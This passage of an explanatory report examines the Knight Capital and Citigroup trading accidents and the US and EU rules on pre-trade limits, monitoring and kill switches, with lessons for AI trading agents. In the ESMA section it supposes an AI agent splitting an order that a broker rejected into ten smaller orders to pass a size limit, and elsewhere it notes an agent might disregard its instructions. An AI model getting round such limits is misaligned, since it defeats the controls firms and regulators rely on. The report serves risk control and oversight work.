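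Knight also had a price limit, which kept orders within 9.5 percent of the best available price. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the open and were meant for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would have let through any number of repeated orders priced within that range.

The limit on total positions also failed, because Knight had not linked it to any control that could block orders. The limit was $2 million and applied to the 33 Account, where Knight's systems put trades they could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. At the average pace, the faulty trades would have passed the limit in less than a second, but SMARS kept sending orders, and the final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight also had no overall capital limit that would stop orders automatically.

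Knight relied on staff to catch what these limits missed. Its main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had happened. It produced no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also fell behind when volume was high, and its reports on 1 August were inaccurate. Staff had no rule for when to stop the system, and because the 33 Account combined trades from several sources, they could see a huge position but could not quickly tell what was creating it.

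When the SEC's market access rule took effect in July 2011, about a year before the accident, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. That October, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not examine whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In 2013 it paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

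### Hindsight and the SEC's findings

Allspaw argues in Kitchen Soap that engineers should not treat the SEC order as an accident investigation. The SEC's task was to compare Knight's conduct with the rules, so it focused on what people failed to do. Its order does not explain why the technician believed that all eight servers had the new code, or why removing that code seemed likely to fix the problem. In US aviation, one body regulates airlines and another investigates crashes, but electronic trading has no independent investigator. Allspaw also objects that a phrase such as "reasonably designed" is easy to apply once a system has failed, even though Knight's controls had been the same the day before.

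A reader replied under the essay that the SEC had required checks at the point of market access well before the accident, so this criticism did not depend on hindsight. The reply is persuasive about the missing output check, which would have worked whatever the technician or the programmers had done. Allspaw's objection is stronger against the SEC's suggestion that a second technician could have averted the accident. A second technician might have done so, but could also have missed the server.

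### Lessons for AI trading

Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, blamed the firm's infrastructure rather than its quantitative trading tools, according to Information Age's *$440m trading loss triggered by dormant software*. Customers had made the trading decisions, and the software that failed did not learn or assess the market. The case therefore provides no evidence on how often an AI system misreads news, chooses a bad trade or disregards its instructions. The fault was also repeatable, because the same flag would start the same function on the eighth server every time. An LLM agent may behave differently when engineers try to reproduce its mistake, so finding the cause could take even longer.

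The lessons about execution also apply to AI agents, because their orders pass through routers and other conventional software too. For example, an update to an agent could fail in a similar way if developers gave an existing tool a new function but left the old version on some machines. The same instruction from the agent would then have different effects on different machines. Restoring an earlier model would not fix this, and could make it worse if that model relied on the tool's old function.

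*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) provides some evidence on how quickly people stop a trading system that does use AI. It studies Tyler Capital, a London firm whose machine-learning system develops its own strategies and trades futures at high speed. In February 2017, a ship's anchor cut both undersea cables through which the firm monitored the system. The system ran on a server beside the exchange's computers in Illinois, so it could keep trading.

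Tyler Capital was much better prepared than Knight. An automatic alert reached the staff, the head of trading led a predefined procedure, and the kill switch worked. The staff looked for the cause, tried a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange and decided it was not good enough. They took almost 30 minutes to stop the system. The trading itself had not gone wrong, and Min and Borch expect that most firms would respond much faster to a critical failure. A rule that stopped trading automatically whenever monitoring failed would have avoided the delay, but it would also cause some unnecessary stops.

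## Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion basket, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The trader clicked through two confirmation screens, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest. Nobody at Knight saw the faulty orders before they reached the market, whereas a human at Citigroup approved the wrong order. The algorithm was again conventional software, not AI.

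Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices behaviour in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give the same sequence of events but different counts for some of the alerts.

### A value in the wrong field

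The trader worked on the Delta 1 desk, which sells products that track the price of shares or share indices. That morning, Citigroup received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which covers shares from many countries. The bank would lose money on the trade if those shares fell, so the trader set out to hedge part of the risk by selling a basket, a group of orders in many shares that are sent together.

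A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to build such baskets was unavailable. At 08:54, the trader entered the European part directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. A trader could enter the size of a basket in PTE either in dollars, in the "Notional" box, or in units of the index, in the "Quantity" box. The trader typed 58 million into "Quantity", and PTE built a basket of 349 orders in 13 countries. Each unit was worth about $7,700, and both regulators value the basket at $444 billion.

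The trader did check the size, but in a field that was wrong that day. The field normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's closing price, which came from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so PTE used a price of −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, close enough to the number the trader expected, and the trader clicked "Execute". *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the minus sign was easy to overlook. On a sale, it may even have looked correct.

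Other fields on the same screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them. An error message or an empty field might have prompted a second look, but the trader saw a plausible number and had no reason to check further.

### 711 warnings and two clicks

At 08:56, PTE opened a pop-up called "Trade Limit Warning" that listed 711 messages but showed only 18 lines at a time. At three seconds a line, reading them all would have taken more than half an hour. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling through the list, and chose to override.

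Most of the messages came from soft blocks on single orders worth more than $50 million or larger than 30 percent of a share's average daily volume. In the basket the trader had intended, the average order would have been worth about $166,000. Another soft block, on baskets above $100 million, should have produced the most useful warning. But it needed the missing market data too, so it produced only a message that PTE could not find the basket's value. According to the PRA, the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read it.

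One broken feed had therefore disabled both the trader's check and the warning meant to back it up. PTE could have blocked any basket it was unable to value, much as FIA wants systems to reject orders without a size limit. This would have delayed some trades on mornings when the data failed.

The trader could not override the hard blocks. They stopped any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages among the 711, while the FCA gives only the number of orders stopped. The two figures would be consistent if seven of the orders had broken both limits.

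PTE then displayed a "Final Trade Confirmation" box listing 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion in total, more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. This was the best opportunity for human review, because the box was short and its total was accurate. The trader clicked "OK", and neither regulator explains why.

The basket passed through these barriers, with values as the regulators report them:

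| Barrier | What it stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's check of the value field | Nothing | $444 billion |
| Soft blocks in the pop-up | Nothing | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | Nothing | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the algorithmic trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
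| Trader's cancellation at 09:10:30 | All unsold shares | $1.4 billion already sold |

Before trading began, every check that relied on the trader's attention failed, and only software stopped any of the basket. Some of this was luck, since CitiSmart, the bank's algorithmic trading system, rejected seven orders worth $7 billion because data were missing or markets were closed for the holiday, not because the orders were too large.

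### Learning to ignore a pop-up

Linklaters argues that traders may have learned from the screen to dismiss warnings, much as people learn to accept websites' terms and conditions unread. The PRA describes an earlier incident that supports this. In November 2020, a trader on the Delta 1 desk closed the same kind of pop-up while hedging a client's $12.5 million basket. The warning was valid because a software update had wrongly put price limits on the bank's own orders. The trader noticed the problem only when the orders took too long to execute. The trader indicated that traders often received the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits.

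Three months before that incident, the bank's internal auditors had reported that nobody in the region was monitoring whether overrides of PTE's soft blocks were appropriate. Managers therefore had no good way to discover that a warning had become routine. This does not prove that habit caused the 2022 mistake, because neither notice covers how often traders overrode warnings or what this trader was thinking.

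The FCA says that well-designed pop-ups give traders a chance to pause and reconsider. PTE could have put the largest problem first, kept routine data faults off the list and required a separate response to a warning about the whole basket. It could also have asked the trader to retype the intended total before sending the order. If the trader had typed $58 million, software could have detected the mismatch with $196 billion without relying on anyone to spot it.

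People who approve an AI agent's orders face a similar task. After approving fifty sensible proposals in a row, they have little reason to read the next one closely, and they may know less about it than traders know about orders they typed themselves. The Citigroup case involved one person and no AI, so we can't tell from it how often such approval fails. AllPath's trial of an agent with and without human approval provides more direct evidence.

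### How slow execution limited the damage

CitiSmart received 284 orders worth $189 billion and began to execute them at 08:56:40. The trader had selected a VWAP algorithm, which tries to match the volume-weighted average price. It splits each parent order into child orders and sends them out gradually, trading more at times of day when the share's volume is usually higher.

This schedule limited how much was sold before the trader cancelled. If the algorithm had sold the $189 billion at an even pace until continental markets closed at 16:30 London time, it would have sold about $5.8 billion by then. It actually sold $1.4 billion, less than 1 percent of what it had received. If it had sent all the orders to the market at once, the trader would have been too late to stop the sale of any share for which there was a buyer.

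Four controls inside CitiSmart also slowed the selling by automatically suspending 242 of the 284 orders, most of them because the algorithm was sending messages too quickly. By the time the orders were cancelled, 283 of the 284 had been partly filled. The 42 orders that were not suspended, worth $24.6 billion, could still trade.

One of the four controls suspended an order when the share's price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. On 2 May, it suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The PRA believes a 5 percent threshold would have significantly reduced the sales. It probably would not have stopped them, because the main index of these shares fell by only about 4 percent and many shares may never have moved by 5 percent.

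The VWAP algorithm based its schedule on historical volumes, so unlike Waddell & Reed's algorithm in 2010, it did not speed up when trading surged. But neither algorithm checked whether its order was too large.

The trader noticed a problem by accident at 09:07, while checking that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The system that shows the risk on each trading book should have shown a long position of $1.075 billion, one that gains when prices rise. Instead, it showed a short position of $800 million in mostly European shares, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader went back to PTE, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after sending it.

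In the exposure formula, detection took a little over ten minutes, and deciding and stopping took another three and a half. At the average pace of about $1.7 million a second, those last three and a half minutes added roughly $350 million of sales. Neither notice explains why cancelling took several attempts, a delay that a working kill switch should avoid. Knight's router traded somewhat faster, but the main difference is that it ran about three times as long.

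Slicing also hid the order's full size from other traders and the exchanges, which could see only the child orders. An exchange's cap on order size would therefore not have revealed the $189 billion behind them. Only Citigroup could see the whole order, so its own staff had to use the extra time that slicing gave them.

### Alerts that reached the wrong people

Citigroup also had people on the loop. The Algorithmic Service Desk monitored orders from the bank's own traders, but it was short-staffed, with one post vacant for a year. Its staff were on scheduled leave that morning. At 08:48, eight minutes before the order went out, the desk handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk, which normally looked after outside clients' orders.

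Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, CitiSmart generated 284 information alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The alerts did not delay the orders. The PRA notes that staff could see on the monitoring screen that all the alerts came from one desk and one trader. Calling the trader could have ended the selling within a minute or two, but the Electronic Execution desk did not escalate the alerts.

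The desk spent the next minutes trying to find out why the market was falling. Its staff rang other trading desks, read newswires and answered questions from clients, but did not at first connect the fall to an order on their own screen. A senior manager told them of Citigroup's part in it after the trader had cancelled the order.

A separate team, E-Trading Risk and Controls, watched for signs of disorderly markets, using a system that filtered the alerts before the team saw them. The regulators are inconsistent about which alerts it removed. The FCA says in its account of the day that it removed all but eight of the information alerts, and the PRA says in its summary that it removed 226 of 234 suspension alerts, but each notice uses the other description elsewhere. The missing alerts were probably suspension alerts, because 226 is also the number of suspensions for excessive messages. Either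 way, the team saw only eight alerts and missed most of the order's value.

The team emailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, so even a prompt reply would have made no difference to it. The desk did not answer, and the team followed up four hours later.

Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges had trouble reaching anyone who could explain the fall. According to the Finnish exchange's account in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, they tried to call the person Citigroup had registered as head of trading, who no longer held the job. After several calls, Nasdaq learned the cause at 10:09 London time, about an hour after the cancellation. Citigroup objected that the former head was only one of five contacts it had registered. That may be a fair defence on a normal day, but the delay would have been more serious if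 the algorithm had still been selling.

These failures resemble the 97 unread emails at Knight. In both cases, software flagged something unusual early, but the alerts went to people who were not expected to act on them immediately. At Citigroup, though, the information was on a live monitoring screen that someone was responsible for watching. An automatic hold would have been safer. For example, CitiSmart could have paused all orders from the desk when 284 of them set off size alerts within six seconds, until a person released them.

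### The limit that New York had

Both regulators say the main missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's Delta 1 desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 the bank had set it at $4 billion. The bank had never extended it to the version of PTE used in London. The mistaken basket was 111 times the New York limit, so the same limit in London would have cancelled all 349 orders before any reached the algorithm.

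The mistake was clearest in the basket's total, which limits on single orders could not check. A basket spreads a large total over many smaller orders, so with a cap of $2 billion on each order, a basket of 349 orders could in principle reach $698 billion without breaking the cap. Citigroup later cut the cap to $250 million, which would still allow a basket of about $87 billion with the same number of orders.

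Another hard block, in PTE, rejected any order sent straight to the market that was larger than 95 percent of the share's average daily volume. PTE did not apply this limit to orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that doing so would have blocked the entire basket.

A $4 billion limit would still let smaller mistakes through. If a trader wanted to sell $500,000 of shares and typed 500,000 into the quantity box, the basket would be worth about $3.8 billion and would pass. That is more than Citigroup sold on 2 May. A lower limit would reduce the possible damage, but it would also block more legitimate hedges, which the firm would have to release by hand. A firm could set different limits for different traders, or compare each basket with the client trade it is supposed to hedge.

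By 13 May, Citigroup had added the $4 billion basket limit and the 95 percent volume limit, lowered the cap on single orders and returned the price control to 5 percent. Linklaters reads the two notices as more prescriptive than the regulators' earlier guidance. The regulators now expect hard blocks on the basket's value, each order's value, its share of daily volume and its distance from a target price. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, has its own expectations for hard and soft blocks.

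### Earlier trouble with controls

Regulators had been pressing Citigroup about its trading controls for years. In August 2020, the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. In a self-assessment delivered in March 2021, Citigroup reported weaknesses on all 11 issues raised, and it then planned 59 fixes. The bank kept the regulator informed and completed much of the work, but it still had no London basket limit in May 2022.

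In an earlier accident, Citigroup had lost a control without noticing. In January 2021, its technology staff switched off some checks in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them. A software bug also switched off the router's control against duplicate orders. That May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second in one company's shares. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had stopped the orders by 14:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 of them. The monitoring teams had received no alert because the control that would have sent one was off.

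Citigroup tested each system's controls separately but did not test how a mistaken order would move from the entry screen through the algorithm and the router. The PRA argues that such a test should include a tester overriding a soft block by mistake, because that could let the error pass from one system to the next. A similar test for an AI agent would have a person approve a wrong but properly formatted order, then measure how much of it the remaining controls let through.

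### A five-minute fall and two years of penalties

The MSCI Europe ex UK index, which tracks shares in continental Europe, fell to just over 4 percent below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Nordic markets fell further. According to Nasdaq figures in Finextra, they dropped about 6.5 percent in Denmark, 7 percent in Finland and 8 percent in Sweden, and prices recovered after roughly seven minutes. Fortune (2022) reported that the fall briefly removed €300 billion from the value of European shares.

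That is more than 200 times what Citigroup sold. A fall in a share's price lowers the value of every share in the company, including those that nobody is trading. The UK holiday may also have left fewer buyers than usual. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the fall, but Nasdaq said that Citigroup, the largest seller in its markets at the time, triggered it. The timing supports Nasdaq's view, since the fall began almost as soon as the selling did. But prices recovered after about seven minutes, before the trader cancelled and while the algorithm could still sell.

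Citigroup lost $48 million, or about 3.4 percent of the value it had sold. About four hours after the fall, it asked Nasdaq to cancel trades, but Nasdaq had told reporters that it saw no reason to. A market participant had caused the fall, and the exchange's systems had worked normally.

Citigroup paid more in penalties than it lost on the trades. The FCA fined the bank £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, a total of £61.6 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling. The FCA based its fine on the revenue of the Delta 1 desks that used PTE since May 2013, when New York received the basket limit that London lacked. BaFin (2024), Germany's financial regulator, fined Citigroup's German unit a further €12.975 million, and Nasdaq's exchanges in Stockholm and Helsinki imposed smaller fines.

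Citigroup told Banking Dive that the matter arose from an individual error, which the bank identified and corrected within minutes. The trader made that correction, but none of the bank's monitoring teams had found the error. The German unit had outsourced the monitoring of its algorithmic trading to London. According to Banking Dive, BaFin held that the unit was still responsible for designing a system that could detect manual errors.

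## US and EU rules on order limits and kill switches

US and EU law make a regulated firm responsible for the orders sent through its connection and require the firm to check them automatically. Neither requires a person to approve each order before it reaches a market. The US rule focuses on the moment an order leaves the broker. The EU rules also cover how firms test their algorithms, monitor them during trading and switch them off. Both sets of rules are older than LLM agents but apply equally to orders from them.

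### The US Market Access Rule

Exchanges accept orders only from their members, so most investors trade through a broker. By 2010, some brokers were letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identification code, bypassing the broker's systems. In the form known as "naked access", nobody at the broker checked these orders, although the broker was legally responsible for them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) illustrates the danger with an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it malfunctions and nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

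The SEC ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which brokers have had to follow since July 2011. It covers every broker with direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that also matches buyers and sellers. The broker's controls must reject an order before it reaches the venue if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
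- its price or size is unreasonable, either alone or together with other orders over a short period;
- it appears to duplicate another order;
- the customer or broker may not trade that security, or the order would break another rule that applies before entry.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives its staff's views, allows a broker to use software from an exchange or an outside supplier, but only the broker may change the settings, and the supplier must be independent of the customer. A broker can assign some regulatory checks to another broker that knows the end customer better, but it cannot hand over the financial limits, since a customer who is losing money may be tempted to raise its own limit. By the same logic, limits that a customer writes into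 an AI agent's prompt or code cannot replace the broker's.

Human review cannot replace the automatic checks, because they apply to orders that a trader types as well as orders that a program generates. Manual checks are enough only when no electronic system takes part in the trade, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person. The SEC staff also rejected "chase and cancel", in which the broker lets an excessive order through and immediately sends a cancellation, because the order could trade before the cancellation arrives.

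The rule contains no dollar amounts. Each broker chooses its own limits and must be able to explain how they meaningfully reduce its exposure. It may raise a limit that has started blocking orders if it records why. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends that firms review any automatic controls that reverse temporary changes to credit limits. A similar control at Citigroup could have restored the price threshold that staff loosened in March 2020 and left that way for two years.

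Every year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify that they comply. These steps are a weak safeguard if the review misses the important failure, as Knight's did. The rule covers only securities, such as shares, bonds and options on shares, and not ordinary futures. It would not have applied to the E-mini order in the flash crash even if it had been in force.

The Market Access Rule does not require a kill switch. A credit limit partly substitutes for one by blocking new orders once the customer has used it up, but it leaves earlier orders open. Some exchanges offer their own kill switches, and the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change To Adopt a Kill Switch for NOM* (2015) approved one for Nasdaq's options market. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA asks highly automated firms what controls they use and gives kill switches as an example. After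 an accident, a broker without a kill switch would have to show that its other controls were reasonably designed.

### Article 17 of MiFID II and RTS 6

The EU's main law on investment services is MiFID II, a directive that has applied since January 2018. Its Article 17 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems, suitable trading limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, short for regulatory technical standard. It requires five pre-trade controls, each of which can miss a fault that another would catch:

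| Control | What it blocks | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders priced outside a set range | Endless orders at normal prices |
| Maximum order value | An order worth too much money | A huge trade split into small orders |
| Maximum order volume | An order for too many shares or contracts | A few very expensive contracts |
| Maximum message limit | Too many new orders, changes and cancellations | A slow stream of wrong orders |
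| Repeated-execution throttle | A strategy that has run a set number of times | A single enormous order |

Only designated staff may restart a system that the throttle has disabled. Firms must also set limits on market and credit risk and block any order that could breach them.

RTS 6 allows a firm to override its controls and send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so people examine the rare orders that fail a check while software handles the rest.

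During trading, the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader must both monitor it in real time. Their system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. At the order rate in the SEC's example, a faulty algorithm could send $30 million of orders in that time.

RTS 6 sets no fixed deadline for staff to respond. They must do so "in a timely manner" and take remedial action as soon as possible. At Citigroup, the size alerts all appeared within six seconds, but the order stayed live for about 14 minutes. A fixed deadline would be hard to enforce, and it might push staff into stopping systems before they understood the problem. Without one, the automatic limits have to contain the damage while people investigate. RTS 6 also requires firms to ensure that regulators and venues can reach monitoring staff at all times,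 and to test the contact procedures periodically.

### Tests before and after launch

Before launching or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, that it keeps working in stressed markets and that staff can switch it off when necessary. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates correctly with the trading venue. A person designated by senior management authorises the launch. The firm sets limits in advance on the number of instruments and venues, and on the size of orders and positions. It must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

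Each year, the firm assesses its algorithms, controls and governance against the rules. Its risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies.

The annual assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This shows whether the systems can handle the load, but not whether an AI model would trade sensibly in unfamiliar market conditions.

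RTS 6 also covers brokers that give clients direct electronic access, the European term for trading through the broker's connection. The broker must apply its own controls to every client order, even if the client has controls too, and must be able to stop all of a client's orders.

### The UK after Brexit

The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. The FCA's *MAR 7A.3 Requirements for algorithmic trading* restates the duties in Article 17, and the UK has its own version of RTS 6. Members of a trading venue must notify the FCA immediately if they trade by algorithm. They have 14 days to provide details of their strategies, limits and tests if the FCA asks.

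In July 2026, the FCA proposed moving provisions of RTS 7, the companion standard for trading venues, into its own handbook (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, 2026). It expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027. The law firm does not list RTS 6 among the proposals.

### Who can press a kill switch

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on any or all venues. To cancel selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader, desk or client each order came from. If it doesn't know, it may have to choose between cancelling everything and leaving the faulty orders active.

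RTS 6 uses the term "kill functionality" only for the power to cancel open orders. An algorithm that is still running may count the cancelled orders as incomplete and send them again, so a working kill switch has to block new orders before it cancels the open ones. RTS 6 also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself.

| Level | What the switch stops | Who or what can trigger it | What can still trade |
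|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | One strategy | Its trader, risk staff or an automatic limit | The firm's other strategies |
| Trader or desk | Everything from that person or team | Staff authorised by the firm | Other desks |
| Firm | All the firm's orders on all venues | Staff authorised by the firm | Other firms |
| Broker | One client's orders through that broker | The broker | The client's orders through other brokers |
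| Venue | One member's orders on that venue | The venue, in some cases at another party's request | The member's orders on other venues |

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a policy on when to use its kill switch, but does not specify who in the firm should operate it. Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, must either have access to the switch or be able at all times to contact someone who does.

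Under the EU rules reproduced by Better Regulation, a venue can suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator or the clearing member (the firm that guarantees the member's trades). The clearing house can also request a suspension if its rules allow. The venue must also be able to cancel a member's unfilled orders at the member's request. This gives the member another way to stop trading if its own systems have failed, but it has to contact every venue where it has orders.

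### What is left after the stop

A kill switch cannot undo trades that have already been executed, so the firm has to decide whether to hold, hedge or close the resulting position.

Stopping an algorithm can also increase the firm's risk if it breaks a hedge. Suppose a firm owns $10 million of shares and has hedged them by selling $10 million of index futures. To close both positions, one algorithm starts selling the shares while another buys back the futures. After each has traded $2 million, staff notice a fault in the share algorithm and stop it. The table shows what the firm would hold under different decisions, and the effect if the market then fell 3 percent.

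| Decision | Shares held | Futures still sold | Result of a 3 percent fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let both algorithms finish | None | None | No effect |
| Stop both | $8 million | $8 million | Roughly no effect |
| Stop only the share sales | $8 million | None | Loss of $240,000 |
| Stop only the futures purchases | None | $8 million | Gain of $240,000, but a loss if the market rises |

Stopping only the faulty algorithm leaves the firm with $8 million of unhedged shares, while stopping both would keep the position balanced. But a firm-wide stop can also leave shares unhedged. If a market maker has just bought $2 million of shares and is about to sell futures against them, the kill switch will cancel or block the futures sale.

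The firm then needs to send new orders to repair the hedge, and the kill switch may block those too. An exception for orders that reduce the firm's position would help only if the position records are accurate. Knight's monitoring reports were inaccurate on the day of its accident. RTS 6 requires firms to have alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown. For example, a firm might give a few traders a separate connection through another broker.

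Shutting down an algorithm can also hurt other traders. When a market maker cancels its quotes, the next seller has fewer buyers and may get a worse price. One firm's departure rarely matters in a busy market, but in May 2010 many firms withdrew at once. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, which is hard to guarantee if competitors are shutting theirs down at the same time.

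### Manual and automatic triggers

The main argument for an automatic trigger is speed, as the exposure formula shows. The trigger also works when the person in charge is away from the screen or afraid of halting a profitable desk by mistake.

People are better at judging whether unusual trading is wrong. A burst of orders could come from a software loop or from a sensible response to an election result. Someone who knows the strategy may also see that stopping it would leave half a hedge in place.

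An automatic trigger can be worth having even if it sometimes stops trading unnecessarily. If it does so ten times a year, and each false alarm costs $20,000 in lost business and repaired hedges, the total is $200,000 a year. If the trigger would save $10 million in a real accident, it covers that cost as long as such accidents happen more than once every 50 years. A trigger that shuts down the whole firm would cost much more per false alarm, so it needs a higher threshold.

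Firms can therefore let software stop a single algorithm and leave most firm-wide stops to people, with an automatic limit on total exposure as a backstop. In either case, a person should decide whether to restart, as RTS 6 already requires for the repeated-execution throttle. Someone has to check that the fault is gone and that the system will not resume the instruction that caused it.

### ESMA's 2026 briefing

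ESMA, the EU markets regulator, published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* on 26 February 2026 to guide national authorities in applying these rules. The briefing grew out of a review of pre-trade controls that followed the Nordic flash crash of 2022, which Citigroup's order had set off. The review found that most firms had such controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust.

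The briefing is not binding, and firms do not have to explain why they depart from it. But ESMA encourages national regulators to use it when they authorise or inspect firms. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

#### Human approval does not remove the duties

MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm determines individual parameters of an order with "limited or no human intervention". ESMA applies this definition even if a trader has to approve every order, because the algorithm has still chosen the price, quantity or timing. Human involvement takes an order outside the rules only if people determine all of its trading parameters.

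If an LLM agent recommends a company's shares and a trader decides how many to buy, when and at what price, that isn't algorithmic trading, provided no algorithm handles the execution. But if the agent drafts an order for 500 shares at $40 and the trader clicks "approve", the firm is still subject to the rules on limits, tests and monitoring, even though a human approved the order.

ESMA's reading gives little weight to the words "limited or no human intervention", and a court could disagree with it. But it fits the purpose of the rules, because a person can approve a bad order, as Citigroup's trader did with one thousands of times too large. The drawback is that a small firm whose staff carefully check a few AI-drafted orders a day takes on many of the same duties as a high-speed trading firm, though ESMA allows firms with simpler trading to do less extensive testing.

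#### Hard blocks that stay hard

Firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks as well. Traders should not be able to bypass a hard block by changing its settings, splitting the rejected order into smaller ones or obtaining a third party's consent. If the limit is wrong, the firm must review it thoroughly and involve its risk and compliance functions.

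An AI agent might split an order without intending to evade a limit. If a broker rejects its $2 million purchase as too large, the agent could send ten orders for $200,000 each to complete its task. All ten would pass a limit on individual orders, so the broker also needs a limit on their total value.

ESMA wants soft blocks to trigger at lower thresholds than hard ones and to alert monitoring staff as well as the trader. It recommends that traders have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details, whereas Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 messages with a single click.

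#### Limits on the parent order and its pieces

ESMA considers it insufficient to check only the child orders. It says firms should also apply size limits to the parent order and compare the running total of child orders with the amount the parent allows, because an execution algorithm can get stuck in a loop.

Knight's router got stuck in such a loop, and the firm had no check on the running total. At Citigroup, the parent order itself was far too large and the child orders would have added up to it correctly, so only a limit on the parent order or the whole basket could have helped.

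#### Small changes that add up

Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, but they often make small adjustments to their models that they don't treat as material. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

Suppose a firm increases an algorithm's typical order size by 1 percent every week and retests the algorithm only after a change of more than 10 percent. If it compares each version with the previous week's, it will never retest, even though orders will be 68 percent larger after a year (1.01^52 ≈ 1.68). Comparing each version with the last one tested would lead the firm to retest in the tenth week.

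ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component and replacing an outside supplier or data feed among the changes that may call for new tests. LLM agents complicate this because the supplier may update the language model without the trading firm changing its own code. Under ESMA's guidance, the firm remains fully responsible for algorithms it buys or rents and must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent.

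#### Signals from AI models

ESMA also describes systems in which an AI model produces the trading signal and conventional software turns it into orders, often without human intervention. Pre-trade limits should account for every signal the model could produce. A model might usually invest 2 percent of a portfolio in one share, but if nothing prevents it from investing 100 percent, the firm should set its limits with that in mind. The firm must also be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, and its compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work.

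### Trading under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes strict duties on high-risk systems and requires disclosure for some others. According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently on the high-risk list, though the list is reviewed every year. A firm's trading system therefore does not need the formal assessment that high-risk systems must pass before they go on the market.

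The Act's disclosure duties may still apply if the system interacts directly with people, so a broker whose AI agent talks to customers might have to tell them they are dealing with AI. This disclosure does not show customers whether the agent's orders are safe, and the Act adds no limits on order size or speed. For now, MiFID II and RTS 6 provide those protections.

### What the FCA found in ten firms

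The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined how well ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, follow the UK version of these rules. The FCA read the firms' latest self-assessments and validation reports, then requested data and met the firms to look into particular areas.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Firms launched algorithms slowly, and some sent small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many also reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in another market. Some firms searched for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, which addresses part of the problem ESMA raised six months later.

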